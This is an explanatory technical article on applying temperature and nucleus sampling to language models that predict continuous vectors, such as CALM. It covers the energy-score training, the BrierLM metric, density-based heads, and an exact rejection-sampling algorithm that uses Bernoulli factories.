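# Temperature and nucleus sampling in language models that predict vectors instead of token probabilities

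## How ordinary language models are sampled, and how next-vector models differ

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all models in use write one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampler picks the next token at random in proportion to those probabilities. Temperature and nucleus sampling are two common ways to adjust the probabilities before the pick. Temperature makes the likely tokens more or less dominant, while nucleus sampling removes the unlikely ones.

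A newer kind of model predicts a vector, a row of real numbers that stands for several tokens at once, and a second network turns the vector back into text. The main example is CALM, which Shao, Li and colleagues at Tencent and Tsinghua University presented in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025). The speech and music models of *Continuous Audio Language Models* share the abbreviation but are a separate project. CALM does not produce the list of token probabilities that temperature and nucleus sampling adjust, so anyone who wants those controls has to implement them without it.

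### From logits to a token

The last layer of an ordinary model outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u. The result is an explicit output distribution, meaning that the model computes a probability for each possible next output, and others can read or edit these probabilities. A recent tutorial, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word", because the network produces the whole list of probabilities and choosing from it is a separate step.

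To choose a token, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a segment of length 1, draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and outputs the token whose piece of the segment contains that number. What the model has learned about language affects this choice only through the lengths of the pieces. Because the random number is used only after the network has computed the probabilities, a developer can change the lengths between the softmax and the draw.

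Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing a random number, so it is deterministic. It can miss the most probable sentence, which may begin with a less probable token, and it tends to fall into loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each time a phrase recurs, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a higher probability to another repetition, which is one reason for the loops.

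Sampling from the unedited list has the opposite problem. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so tens of thousands of bad tokens each keep a small probability, and these add up. If they total 3%, the tutorial's illustrative figure, the chance of avoiding all of them over 500 tokens is 0.97^500, which is below one in a million. Each bad token that is sampled then becomes part of the context for everything after it. Holtzman and colleagues called this part of the distribution the "unreliable tail" and blamed it for the incoherence of text from plain sampling.

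### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. The logit z(v) and the logarithm of P(v) differ only by a constant that all tokens share, so dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one:

P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T)

The second form contains no logits, so it defines a tempered distribution for anything that has probabilities, including a model that never computes them. Substitutes for softmax temperature are therefore designed to reproduce this distribution. Values of T below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely.

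Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5, each probability is raised to the power 1/T = 2, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Token C loses about half its probability but can still be sampled. No temperature above zero can remove a token, which is the usual reason for pairing temperature with some form of truncation.

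Top-k sampling, the crudest truncation method, keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. Because k is fixed, the sampler can't adapt to the number of good continuations. With k = 40, it keeps 39 poor continuations of "The capital of France is" along with the one good one. After "The story begins with" there may be hundreds of good continuations, and the sampler would discard most of them.

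Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, so that the number of tokens kept would vary with the shape of the distribution. The sampler adds up token probabilities, starting with the most probable, and stops as soon as the total reaches p. The tokens it has counted form the nucleus, and it divides each one's probability by their total. With p = 0.8 in the three-token example, A and B together reach exactly 0.8, so C is dropped and the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375. A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3, whereas temperature had changed it to 25 to 9. In GPT-2 the nucleus usually held between one and a thousand tokens.

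The order in which temperature and truncation are applied can change the output. With the same three tokens, T = 0.5 and p = 0.6, applying temperature first raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.658. A then fills the nucleus alone, so the output is always A. If truncation comes first, A's probability is still 0.5, which is less than p, so B is also kept and appears about 26% of the time after temperature is applied. The tutorial gives temperature, top-k, top-p as the conventional order. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that llama.cpp, a popular inference program, truncates first by default.

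Default temperatures are moderate. La Rosa found 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp and 1.0 in the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. There is little theory behind these values. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the search for a good temperature as ad hoc experimentation for each application. La Rosa also ran thirteen open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam, and six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, because their text ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer. Every truncation method recovered accuracy at 1.3 for those of the six that went through the full comparison. On the more robust models, no truncation method beat plain temperature sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. So at ordinary settings truncation mostly protects against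 such failures rather than improving accuracy, at least on tasks with one checkable answer.

### One generation step in CALM

Shao and colleagues replaced the list of token probabilities with a vector to make generation faster. An ordinary model runs its entire network once for each token, and a token from a vocabulary of 32,768 entries carries 15 bits of information. Producing four tokens per run would cut the number of runs to a quarter, but a softmax over every possible group of four would need 2^60 entries, or about a billion billion. A vector can hold more information by having more dimensions.

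CALM splits text into chunks of K consecutive tokens and predicts one vector for each chunk. In the main experiments, K is 4. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses each chunk into a latent vector with its encoder and recovers the tokens from that vector with its decoder. The encoder processes each chunk without the surrounding text.

Ten dimensions were enough for the autoencoder to recover more than 99.9% of tokens, but a slight error in the vector could decode to unrelated text, and a generating network always makes slight errors. To train the decoder to handle noise, Shao and colleagues made the encoder output a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension and drew the vector at random from that Gaussian. They also hid 15% of the input tokens and dropped 15% of the vector's entries during training. The final version has 128 dimensions. Its standard deviations settle at about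 0.3, and with that much noise the decoder still recovers over 99.9% of tokens.

With the autoencoder trained and frozen, one step of generation runs as follows.

1. A small network merges the embeddings of the previous four tokens into one input, and the Transformer, the same kind of network that ordinary language models use, processes it together with the earlier inputs. The output is a hidden state, a vector that summarizes the text so far.
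2. The program draws a noise vector, each entry of which is a uniform random number between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. The generative head, a small network with about 10% of the model's parameters, combines the hidden state with the noise and outputs one 128-dimensional latent vector in a single pass.
4. The decoder turns the latent vector into four sets of logits, one per position, and takes the highest-scoring token in each.
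5. The four tokens become the input to the next step.

An ordinary model computes token probabilities and then samples from them at random, whereas CALM takes random noise as an input to the network. Given the same text and the same noise, CALM returns the same four tokens; with fresh noise it may return others. The decoder in step 4 does produce logits, but only for decoding the vector the head has already produced, so they don't show how likely a different chunk was. CALM is thus a likelihood-free model, meaning that it can draw outputs but cannot calculate the probability of any output.

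Step 5 returns to tokens even though the latent vector already contains the same information. Shao and colleagues tried feeding the vector straight back to the Transformer and got clearly worse results, apparently because it had difficulty unpacking such a compact input.

### Training a sampler without likelihoods

Ordinary training adjusts a model so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that really came next. That recipe needs the probability, and CALM has none to offer. Its training relies instead on the energy score, which uses only distances between points. For a model distribution P and a true vector y, the score is

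S(P, y) = E‖x′ − x″‖^α − 2 E‖x − y‖^α

where x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model, E denotes an average over such samples, and α is an exponent that CALM sets to 1. A higher score is better. The second term rewards samples that land close to the data. The first rewards samples that lie apart from one another.

The score needs a spread term because closeness alone can fail to distinguish a model that matches the true distribution from one that always gives the same output. Suppose, in one dimension, that the true answer is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A model that always outputs 0.5, a model that always outputs 0, and a model that outputs 0 and 1 equally often are all at an average distance of 0.5 from the truth. With the spread term included, the two constant models score −1 because they have no spread. Two samples from the third model differ half the time, which raises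 its score to −0.5, the highest of the three.

More generally, the energy score is strictly proper for any α strictly between 0 and 2, meaning that its expected value is highest only when the model's distribution equals the true one. This fails at α = 2. In the same toy case, the model that matches the true distribution and the model that always outputs 0.5 both score −0.5, because with squared distances the expected score depends only on the model's average.

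During training, the program draws eight vectors from the head at each position, compares them with a hundred target vectors drawn from the encoder's Gaussian distribution for the true chunk, and averages the distances. Because the head is differentiable, the training signal passes back through the sampled vectors into the head and the Transformer. The score therefore rewards the head directly for sampling well, without computing probabilities.

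The method came from image generation, where Shao, Meng and Zhou (2025) replaced a Transformer's softmax layer with a small noise-fed network and trained it on the energy score (*Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization*). Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same loss for speech in *Efficient Speech Language Modeling via Energy Distance in Continuous Latent Space*. They call the spread term "repulsive" and point out that without it the loss is close to ordinary regression, which can fail to fit the distribution of the data. The head could also be a diffusion or flow-matching model, which refines a vector over repeated passes, but the energy-trained head needs only one pass.

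### Measuring quality from samples

The usual yardstick for language models is perplexity, a function of the probability that a model gave to the text that actually followed. CALM cannot supply that probability, so Shao and colleagues built a substitute on the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ P(x)²

The first part rewards probability on the true outcome y. The second part, the sum of squared probabilities, penalizes concentration. This sum is the collision rate, the probability that two independent draws are identical.

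The penalty in the Brier score keeps a model from scoring higher by being overconfident. Suppose the true frequencies in the three-token example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the score were just the probability the model gave to the outcome, a model that reports those frequencies would average 0.38, while a model that always gives A a probability of 1 would average 0.5. Under the Brier score, the first model averages 0.38 and the second averages zero.

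Both parts of the score can be estimated by sampling. The estimator draws two outputs from the model, adds one point for each that matches the true text, and subtracts one if the two match each other. A pair therefore scores 1 if at least one output is right, −1 if both make the same mistake, and 0 if they make different mistakes. A single pair gives only a crude estimate, but the average over many pairs converges to the exact Brier score without requiring any probabilities to be computed.

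BrierLM, the metric in the CALM paper, is the geometric mean of this estimator's scores on sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, multiplied by 100. The scores look low because four-token sequences rarely match exactly. On this scale, one small CALM model scored 21.8 on single tokens, 1.25 on four-token sequences and 4.70 overall.

BrierLM also works for ordinary language models, so Shao and colleagues checked it against cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on their Transformer baselines. The two agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.991 (negative because lower cross-entropy is better). CALM itself has no cross-entropy to compare with, so the case for trusting BrierLM there depends on the mathematics of the Brier score.

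### What CALM achieves, and at what size

Shao and colleagues trained their models on about 230 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and tested them on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives their main results with K = 4, starting with the model that needed the least compute to train. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and CALM's FLOP counts include the autoencoder.

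| Model | BrierLM | Training FLOPs (×10^20) | Inference FLOPs per token (×10^8) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-M | 5.72 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 371M |
| Transformer-S | 6.05 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 281M |
| CALM-L | 6.58 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 735M |
| Transformer-M | 7.07 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 465M |
| CALM-XL | 8.53 | 19.5 | 9.4 | 1.82B |
| Transformer-L | 8.98 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 849M |

The main comparison is between CALM-M and Transformer-S. CALM-M needs 44% fewer operations to train and 34% fewer to run, but it has more parameters to store. Shao and colleagues call the two models comparable, though CALM-M performs worse, scoring 5.72 against 6.05.

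It is fairer to compare each CALM model with a Transformer that uses the same amount of compute. Linear interpolation between the published scores of Transformers of neighboring size gives a rough estimate, which is not from the paper. With CALM-L's training compute, a Transformer would score about 6.3, while CALM-L scores 6.58. With CALM-XL's training compute, it would score about 8.4, while CALM-XL scores 8.53, a difference too small to rely on. A Transformer that used as much compute as CALM-XL to generate text would score about 7.5. At the largest size, CALM's advantage is therefore almost entirely in the compute needed to generate text.

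The gain comes from chunking several tokens into each vector. With K = 1, where each vector stands for a single token, CALM-L needs more computation than a Transformer and performs worse, because predicting a vector is harder than predicting a token. Raising K to 2 nearly halves the computation with a slight loss of quality, and at K = 4 the model performs better than a Transformer that uses the same amount of computation. At K = 8 quality drops further, which Shao and colleagues tentatively attribute to the limited capacity of their models.

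Smaller trials, with 12-layer models and shorter training runs, indicate how much each design choice contributes. The full design scored 4.70. Feeding back latent vectors instead of tokens lowered the score to 3.25, and training the autoencoder only for reconstruction lowered it to 3.99. Using two model samples per position in the energy loss, instead of eight, gave 4.37, while using twelve gave 4.72 but took 13% more training compute. Setting the exponent α to 2 reduced the score to zero, as the theory predicts.

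These models are small by current standards. The largest CALM model has 1.82 billion parameters, compared with around a hundred billion for a large language model, according to the 2026 tutorial. The published comparisons measure how well CALM predicts encyclopedia text and do not cover instruction-following, long reasoning or safety training. Shao and colleagues say it is an open question whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

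Large Concept Models also predict vectors, one per sentence. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) groups them with CALM and notes that such designs need their own decoding procedures. Naparstek's *Projected Autoregression* (2026) adapts an existing 3-billion-parameter model to predict one vector per token and output the vocabulary entry nearest to it. The adapted model's text was less repetitive than that of an ordinary model with top-p at 0.95, but it scored lower on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human writing (0.849 against 0.946).

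## What it means for a model to have no explicit output distribution

A softmax layer supports temperature and nucleus sampling because it computes the probability of every possible next token before the sampler picks one. CALM computes no such probabilities. Other models that generate vectors do compute probabilities, but some of these are for vectors instead of text, and others are for text but are computed only after a random vector has determined most of the wording. The four main designs differ in what a developer can read and edit.

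### Models that can only sample

In CALM, the probability of producing a latent vector near some target depends on how much of the input noise the generative head maps there. Calculating it would require running the head backwards to find every noise vector that produces a result close to the target. There is no practical way to do this because the head is a stack of ordinary network layers with no exact inverse. Shao and colleagues therefore call the density intractable.

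Each chunk still has a definite probability after a given text. A developer can estimate it by running the head many times and counting how often the chunk appears. This works for common chunks, but even a rough estimate for a one-in-a-million chunk takes several million draws. The head has no logits to divide by T and no ranking to cut off at p, so a developer can only change the head's inputs, such as the noise, or choose among finished draws.

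### Models that compute a density over vectors

A continuous model can output infinitely many vectors, and the probability of any exact one is zero. Such a model therefore uses latent density, which is probability per unit of volume. Normalizing flow heads and Gaussian mixture heads can calculate this density.

A normalizing flow is a network with an exact inverse. To find the density at a vector z, the program runs the network in reverse to recover the noise that would have produced z, looks up the density of that noise, and corrects for stretching:

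log p(z) = log p_noise(f(z)) + log |det J_f(z)|

Here f maps a vector back to noise. The last term uses the determinant of f's matrix of derivatives, which is the factor by which f expands or shrinks volume around z. For example, if generation doubles every noise value in one dimension, f halves every generated value. The density at a generated value is half the density at the corresponding noise value, because the same probability covers twice the length.

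*Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole language model, TarFlowLM, on this formula. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow only for reasoning. Its model, adapted from the open-weight Qwen3-8B-Base, samples 64 vectors as a hidden train of thought and then writes its answer with an ordinary softmax. It therefore has two temperatures, which the worked examples set to 0.9 for the vectors and 0.6 for the answer. Because the density of every sampled vector is available, Tu, Fu and colleagues could also apply reinforcement learning to the hidden reasoning, which raised the average pass rate on five programming benchmarks from 68.8% to 70.1%.

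A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities, and a network can describe one by outputting the weight, center and width of each component. Tschannen, Eastwood and Mentzer (2023), in *GIVT*, introduced such a head for Transformers that generate images, and they looked for a continuous counterpart to each standard sampling method:

- For temperature, they multiplied the variances of the Gaussians by a constant.
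- For nucleus sampling, they considered cutting off the tails of a single Gaussian in each dimension, but dropped the idea because its effect was similar to that of shrinking the variance.
- Beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial outputs at each step, carried over unchanged because it needs only the log-density of each candidate.
- Top-k had no counterpart, since a continuous distribution has no list from which to keep k entries.

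Shao and colleagues argue that GIVT is limited because a mixture of Gaussians is too restricted a family to fit complicated distributions, and that later heads overcame this limitation.

Gaussian mixtures have since returned in *AURAL* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained speech models to predict ten future reasoning vectors at a time from a mixture with four components. The components appear to represent different lines of reasoning. When the model continued once from each component, 38.9% of questions received at least two meaningfully different correct solutions, compared with 12.8% when all four samples came from a single component.

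AURAL makes temperature part of the density. At temperature τ, it divides the logits of the mixture weights by τ and multiplies each component's covariance by τ². It uses the resulting density both to sample vectors and to score them during reinforcement learning, so each vector is scored under the distribution it was sampled from. As in the model of Tu and colleagues, the spoken or written answer still comes from a normal token softmax.

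### Why the density of a vector is not the probability of a chunk

Because CALM's decoder always takes the highest-scoring tokens, every latent vector decodes to exactly one chunk. The decoder in effect divides the vector space into regions, one for each chunk. The probability of a chunk c is the latent density added up over its whole region:

P(c) = ∫ p(z) dz, over all z that decode to c

Both P(c) and p(z) depend on the preceding text. The regions of vectors that decode to the same output are large, since the decoder tolerates noise of about 0.3 in each of 128 dimensions, which moves a vector by roughly 0.3 × √128, or 3.4 units. The integral over such a region has no simple formula. A program can estimate it by sampling vectors and counting how many decode to c, but this method also works for CALM and doesn't require a density.

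Applying temperature to the density instead of the chunk probabilities can give a very different result, as a simple calculation shows (it is not from any of the papers). Suppose only two chunks, A and B, can come next, each with probability 0.5. The vectors for each chunk follow a 128-dimensional Gaussian that lies almost entirely inside that chunk's region, and B's Gaussian is 5% wider than A's in every dimension. Tempering the chunk probabilities at T = 0.5 squares and rescales them, so they stay equal.

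Squaring the latent density instead makes chunk A appear about 515 times as often as chunk B, even though the model assigned them equal probability. In one dimension, the area under a squared Gaussian is 1/(2σ√π), where σ is its standard deviation, so chunk A's narrower Gaussian keeps 1.05 times as much area as chunk B's. Over 128 dimensions, these factors multiply to 1.05^128, or about 515.

The bias can also reverse which chunk the model outputs more often. If the wider chunk B has a probability of 0.9 and A has 0.1, the correct distribution at T = 0.5 makes B 81 times as likely as A. Squaring the density instead makes A about 6 times as likely as B, so the cooled model usually outputs the chunk that was originally less likely. The distortion is smaller closer to T = 1, with a factor of about 4.8 at T = 0.8. Above T = 1 it changes direction, and at T = 2 the wider chunk gains a factor of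 about 23. The widths depend on how training arranged the vector space and may be unrelated to how likely the text is.

A mixture head avoids the problem when each component corresponds to one chunk, because each component's weight is then a chunk probability. Of the two published temperature rules, GIVT's scales the variance, which pulls the vectors closer to the center of each component but does not change the weights, so the decoded text would have the same distribution at every temperature below 1. AURAL's rule also sharpens the weights. At τ = 0.5, it changes the ratio between weights of 0.9 and 0.1 from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, the same ratio softmax temperature would give.

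AURAL's rule can do this because it does not temper the latent density exactly. Raising a Gaussian to the power 1/τ would multiply its covariance by τ, not τ², and tempering the mixture exactly would also give narrow components extra weight. That extra weight causes the 515-to-1 error, and the rule leaves it out. But in AURAL the components describe steps of reasoning rather than chunks of text, so its temperature has no such exact meaning for the final answer.

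### Models that compute token probabilities after drawing a vector

Some models draw a latent vector first and then use a decoder that outputs probabilities for the tokens. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, present one such system from ByteDance, called Cola DLM. It turns noise into a block of latent vectors over repeated passes, and a decoder then produces text from those vectors and the prompt. Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *AURORA-LM*, follow the same plan with a different autoencoder. In both models, the probability of a text x is

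p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

where p(x | z) is the decoder's probability for x given the vectors z. CALM's formula is the special case in which p(x | z) is 1 for a single chunk and 0 for all others.

After drawing z, a developer can compute p(x | z) token by token and apply temperature or top-p to it. These controls affect only the choices that z has left open. In Cola DLM, the latent vectors are meant to carry the overall meaning while the decoder chooses the wording, so the wording may still vary. Liang and colleagues designed AURORA-LM's vectors to preserve the exact words, which probably leaves its decoder few choices. To trade diversity for quality, AURORA-LM instead offers a guidance weight that acts on the vectors as the model generates them.

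The probability of a text without regard to z is harder to obtain, and Guo and colleagues can only estimate it.

1. The encoder proposes several sets of latent vectors that could stand for the text.
2. The decoder computes how probable the text is under each set.
3. The program computes the latent density of each set by following the generation path back to the noise and keeping track of how volume changes along the way. In high dimensions it estimates the change in volume with random test vectors.
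4. It multiplies the results of steps 2 and 3, divides by the encoder's own density for the proposal, and averages over the sets.

To score a response to a prompt, the program estimates the log-probability of the prompt and response together and subtracts the estimate for the prompt alone. Averaging the logarithms in step 4 underestimates the log-probability on average, and so does taking the logarithm of the average, though usually by less. The difference between two such estimates can therefore be too high or too low. Guo and colleagues also report a mismatch between their likelihood estimates and the quality of the generated text. The procedure can score existing text, but it does not produce a list of possible continuations to edit.

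### The leftover softmax in CALM's decoder

CALM's generative head selects a chunk of tokens when it selects a latent vector. The decoder's logits only indicate which tokens that vector encodes, so applying temperature to them would not control how the head selects between chunks.

Lowering the temperature does nothing, because the decoder already takes the highest-scoring token, which is the limit as T approaches zero. Raising it adds mistakes. Suppose, as an illustration in line with the reported accuracy, that the decoder gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 1,000 other tokens. At T = 1.5, the correct token's probability falls to 0.91, and about a third of four-token chunks contain at least one error. At T = 2, it falls to 0.50, and 94% of chunks contain at least one error.

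Raising the decoder's temperature produces wrong tokens rather than alternative continuations of the text. If the vector encodes "sat on the mat", the decoder may replace "mat" with a token that has a similar encoding, but it will not switch to "slept by the fire", which belongs to a different region of the vector space. The decoder receives only the vector, so it cannot check whether a replacement fits the preceding sentence. It would also sample the four positions separately, so an error in one would not lead to a matching change in the others. CALM then feeds the chunk, including any wrong tokens, back into the Transformer as context for the next step.

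### Models that classify tokens at every step

A model that generates continuous vectors can also keep token probabilities throughout generation. In *Large Flow Language Models*, Chavan, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted existing Qwen models to build Lafa, in sizes up to 8 billion parameters. Lafa represents each token in a block by its embedding, the vector the network uses for that token, and generates the block by gradually turning noise into embeddings.

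At each step, the network outputs a probability for every vocabulary token at each position in the block. For each position, the program averages the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and moves the noisy vector part of the way toward that average. After the last step, it outputs the most probable token at each position. A developer can therefore read ordinary token probabilities at any step. Chavan and colleagues describe using them to accept a draft when the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold.

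One limitation of these lists as a substitute for an explicit output distribution is that they treat each position separately, so they do not give the probability of the block as a whole. Suppose the next two tokens are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". At the start of generation the block is pure noise, so an ideal network would give "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first position and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. Sampling the two positions independently would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

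The meaning of the lists also changes during generation. As the noise turns into one of the two city names, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and by the last step they resemble those of CALM's decoder. Raising the temperature at that step would mostly add errors. Changing the lists at earlier steps would change the rest of the generation path, but the finished text would not generally follow the tempered distribution.

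Lafa has a more direct solution because it can still predict the next token in the ordinary way. In its fastest mode, the model drafts a block in one step and accepts the longest initial part that matches its own greedy next-token predictions. This produces the same output as greedy decoding, and the 7-billion-parameter version generates text up to 2.54 times as fast as an ordinary model of comparable quality. The next-token predictor computes an explicit output distribution, so developers can apply any standard sampling method to it, at some loss of speed.

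### Why the type of head matters more than continuity

TarFlowLM generates a continuous vector at each step, but it can come close to an ordinary softmax. It assigns each vocabulary token a Gaussian in the vector space. In its most successful version, the Transformer predicts one mixture weight for each token, and these weights sum to one. If the Gaussians barely overlap, a vector drawn from a token's Gaussian almost always decodes to that token, so the weight is nearly the token's probability. In a model with a single layer of this kind, a developer could apply temperature, top-k or top-p to the weights as in an ordinary model.

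This version also fitted text best. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Zhang and colleagues report a perplexity of at most 148.2 for a simple flow without mixtures and at most 22.6 for the version with one weight per token. Lower is better, and an ordinary Transformer reached 17.5. The improvement suggests that modeling text requires a head that can keep many alternatives separate, as a softmax does.

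CALM lacks a density because Shao and colleagues chose a fast and accurate head, not because it predicts vectors. They also tried replacing this energy-trained head with a flow-matching head, which generates the same kind of latent vector and whose density could in principle be computed with the method Guo and colleagues use for Cola DLM. The flow-matching version learned faster at first but ended with a lower BrierLM score. It also needed about four steps per vector to come close to its best quality, while the energy-trained head needed one.

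Chunking limits the alternatives. One mixture weight per token is practical, but one for every possible four-token chunk would require the list of 2^60 entries that CALM was designed to avoid. A flow-matching head avoids the list but provides only the density of individual vectors. To apply temperature correctly to text, a developer would still have to add up that density over the region of vectors that decode to each chunk, so it may be simpler to draw several chunks and compare the decoded text.

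## Drawing from an exact temperature using samples alone

Shao and colleagues give an algorithm that draws chunks from CALM at a chosen temperature below 1 without computing probabilities. It treats the model as a base sampler, a black box that returns one chunk per draw at its natural randomness (T = 1). Because the algorithm compares decoded text rather than vectors, it tempers the chunk probabilities themselves and avoids the errors of tempering latent density.

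The simpler method of drawing a batch of chunks, using each chunk's frequency as an estimate of its probability, and raising the estimates to the power 1/T gives biased results. At T = 1/2, for example, a chunk with probability 0.2 should get a weight of 0.04, but the square of its frequency in ten draws averages 0.056, because random error in the frequency raises the average of its square. *Combinatorial Bernoulli Factories with Polynomially Many Coins* (Paes Leme and Niazadeh, 2026) notes that such a plug-in estimate stays biased at every sample size unless the function is affine, meaning its graph is a straight line. Larger batches shrink the error, which is enough for many purposes. But *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2022) points out that small errors can compound when sampling is one step of a repeated process. CALM is such a process, since each chunk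 becomes context for the next.

### Accepting only identical draws

At T = 1/2, the tempered distribution is proportional to P(x)², which is the probability that two independent draws both equal x. A program can therefore draw two chunks, output the chunk if they match, and start over if they differ. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, 100 attempts produce on average 25 pairs of A, 9 pairs of B, 4 pairs of C and 62 mismatches. A makes up 25 of the 38 matching pairs, or 0.658, the same share as under softmax temperature.

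The same method works for T = 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For T = 1/n, the program draws n chunks and accepts only if they are all identical. The probability that all n are chunk x is P(x)^n.

After a mismatch, the program has to discard every draw. If it kept the first chunk and redrew until it found a match, every first chunk would eventually be accepted, and the output would follow the original distribution.

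### Temperatures between these values

For other temperatures below 1, Shao and colleagues split 1/T into a whole number n and a fraction α. At T = 0.4, for example, 1/T is 2.5, so n = 2 and α = 0.5. The n draws all produce chunk x with probability P(x)^n, and a second stage must then accept x with probability P(x)^α.

1. Draw n chunks. If they are not all identical, start over. If they are, their common value x becomes the candidate.
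2. If α is zero, output x.
3. Otherwise, draw another chunk. If it equals x, output x.
4. If it differs, start over from step 1 with probability α/i, where i is the number of redraws made so far for this candidate. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The extreme values of α show why the second stage can produce a fractional power. If α were 1, the first mismatch would always end the attempt, so the candidate would survive with probability P(x). If α were 0, no mismatch would end the attempt, so the candidate would always survive. When α is between 0 and 1, the candidate gets a limited number of further chances after a mismatch.

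To prove that the survival probability is exactly P(x)^α, write p for P(x). The program reaches redraw k + 1 only if the first k redraws all missed and none of the misses ended the attempt. Multiplying by p, the chance that the next redraw matches, and adding up over all k gives the probability of acceptance:

p × Σ (1−p)^k × (1 − α/1)(1 − α/2)…(1 − α/k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The generalized binomial theorem expands (1−q)^(−s) as a series in which the coefficient of q^k is s(s+1)…(s+k−1)/k!. With s = 1 − α, this coefficient equals the product above, and with q = 1 − p, the series sums to p^(α−1). Multiplying by the p in front gives p^α. The two stages together therefore accept x with probability P(x)^n × P(x)^α = P(x)^(1/T).

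As a numerical check, p = 0.25 and α = 0.5 should give √0.25 = 0.5. The first four redraws contribute 0.250, 0.094, 0.053 and 0.033, which add up to 0.43, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.5.

### Bernoulli factories

The second stage is a Bernoulli factory, a procedure that takes a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown and uses its tosses to produce heads with probability f(p), where f is a known function. In CALM, a toss is a draw, heads means the draw matches the candidate, and f(p) is p^α.

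In 1951 John von Neumann described the first such method, which makes a fair coin out of a biased one. It tosses the coin twice, outputs the first result if the two differ, and repeats if they agree. Heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as tails followed by heads, whatever the bias. Nacu and Peres (2005), in *Fast Simulation of New Coins from Old*, trace what came next. In 1991 Asmussen asked whether tosses could also double an unknown probability, and in 1994 Keane and O'Brien worked out which functions are possible. Apart from constants, f must be continuous and satisfy, for some whole number m,

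min(f(p), 1 − f(p)) ≥ min(p, 1 − p)^m

This condition allows f to approach 0 or 1 only where p does, and no faster than some power of p's distance from the nearer of the two. The function p^α meets the condition, but doubling does not if p can take any value below 1/2, because 2p approaches 1 as p approaches 1/2. Doubling becomes possible if p is known to stay at least some fixed distance below 1/2.

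Keane and O'Brien's result did not give the number of tosses a factory would need. Nacu and Peres left open whether any method for the square root of p needs a finite average number of tosses for every p between 0 and 1. Mendo (2016), in *An asymptotically optimal Bernoulli factory for certain functions*, gave one that does, building on a method by Wästlund. Wästlund's method flips a fair coin until tails outnumber heads, tosses the unknown coin once for each of those tails, and outputs heads if any of these tosses is heads. Mendo's version saves tosses by stopping at the unknown coin's first head, and it works for p^α with any α between 0 and 1. It needs p^(α−1) tosses on average, or 1/√p for the square root. Shao and colleagues use this method unchanged as their second stage.

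### How many draws it takes

The average cost follows from two quantities. An attempt always uses n draws in the first stage. It produces candidate x with probability P(x)^n, after which the second stage uses P(x)^(α−1) draws on average. The attempt succeeds with probability Σ P(x)^(1/T). Because the program repeats independent attempts until one succeeds, the expected total is the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success:

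E[draws] = (n + Σ P(x)^(1/T − 1)) / Σ P(x)^(1/T)

When α is zero, the program skips the second stage and the sum in the numerator disappears. The table applies this formula to the three-token example and to 10,000 equally likely chunks. These figures are not from the CALM paper.

| Temperature | Draws with A, B and C | Draws with 10,000 equally likely chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 10,001 |
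| 0.7 | 4.4 | 10,052 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 20,000 |
| 0.4 | 10.7 | 2.01 million |
| 1/3 | 18.8 | 300 million |

If 10,000 chunks are equally likely, two draws match on average once in 10,000 attempts, and three draws all match once in 100 million. A single ordinary draw would have the right distribution, because equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature. But a program with access only to samples cannot determine in advance that the chunks are equally likely.

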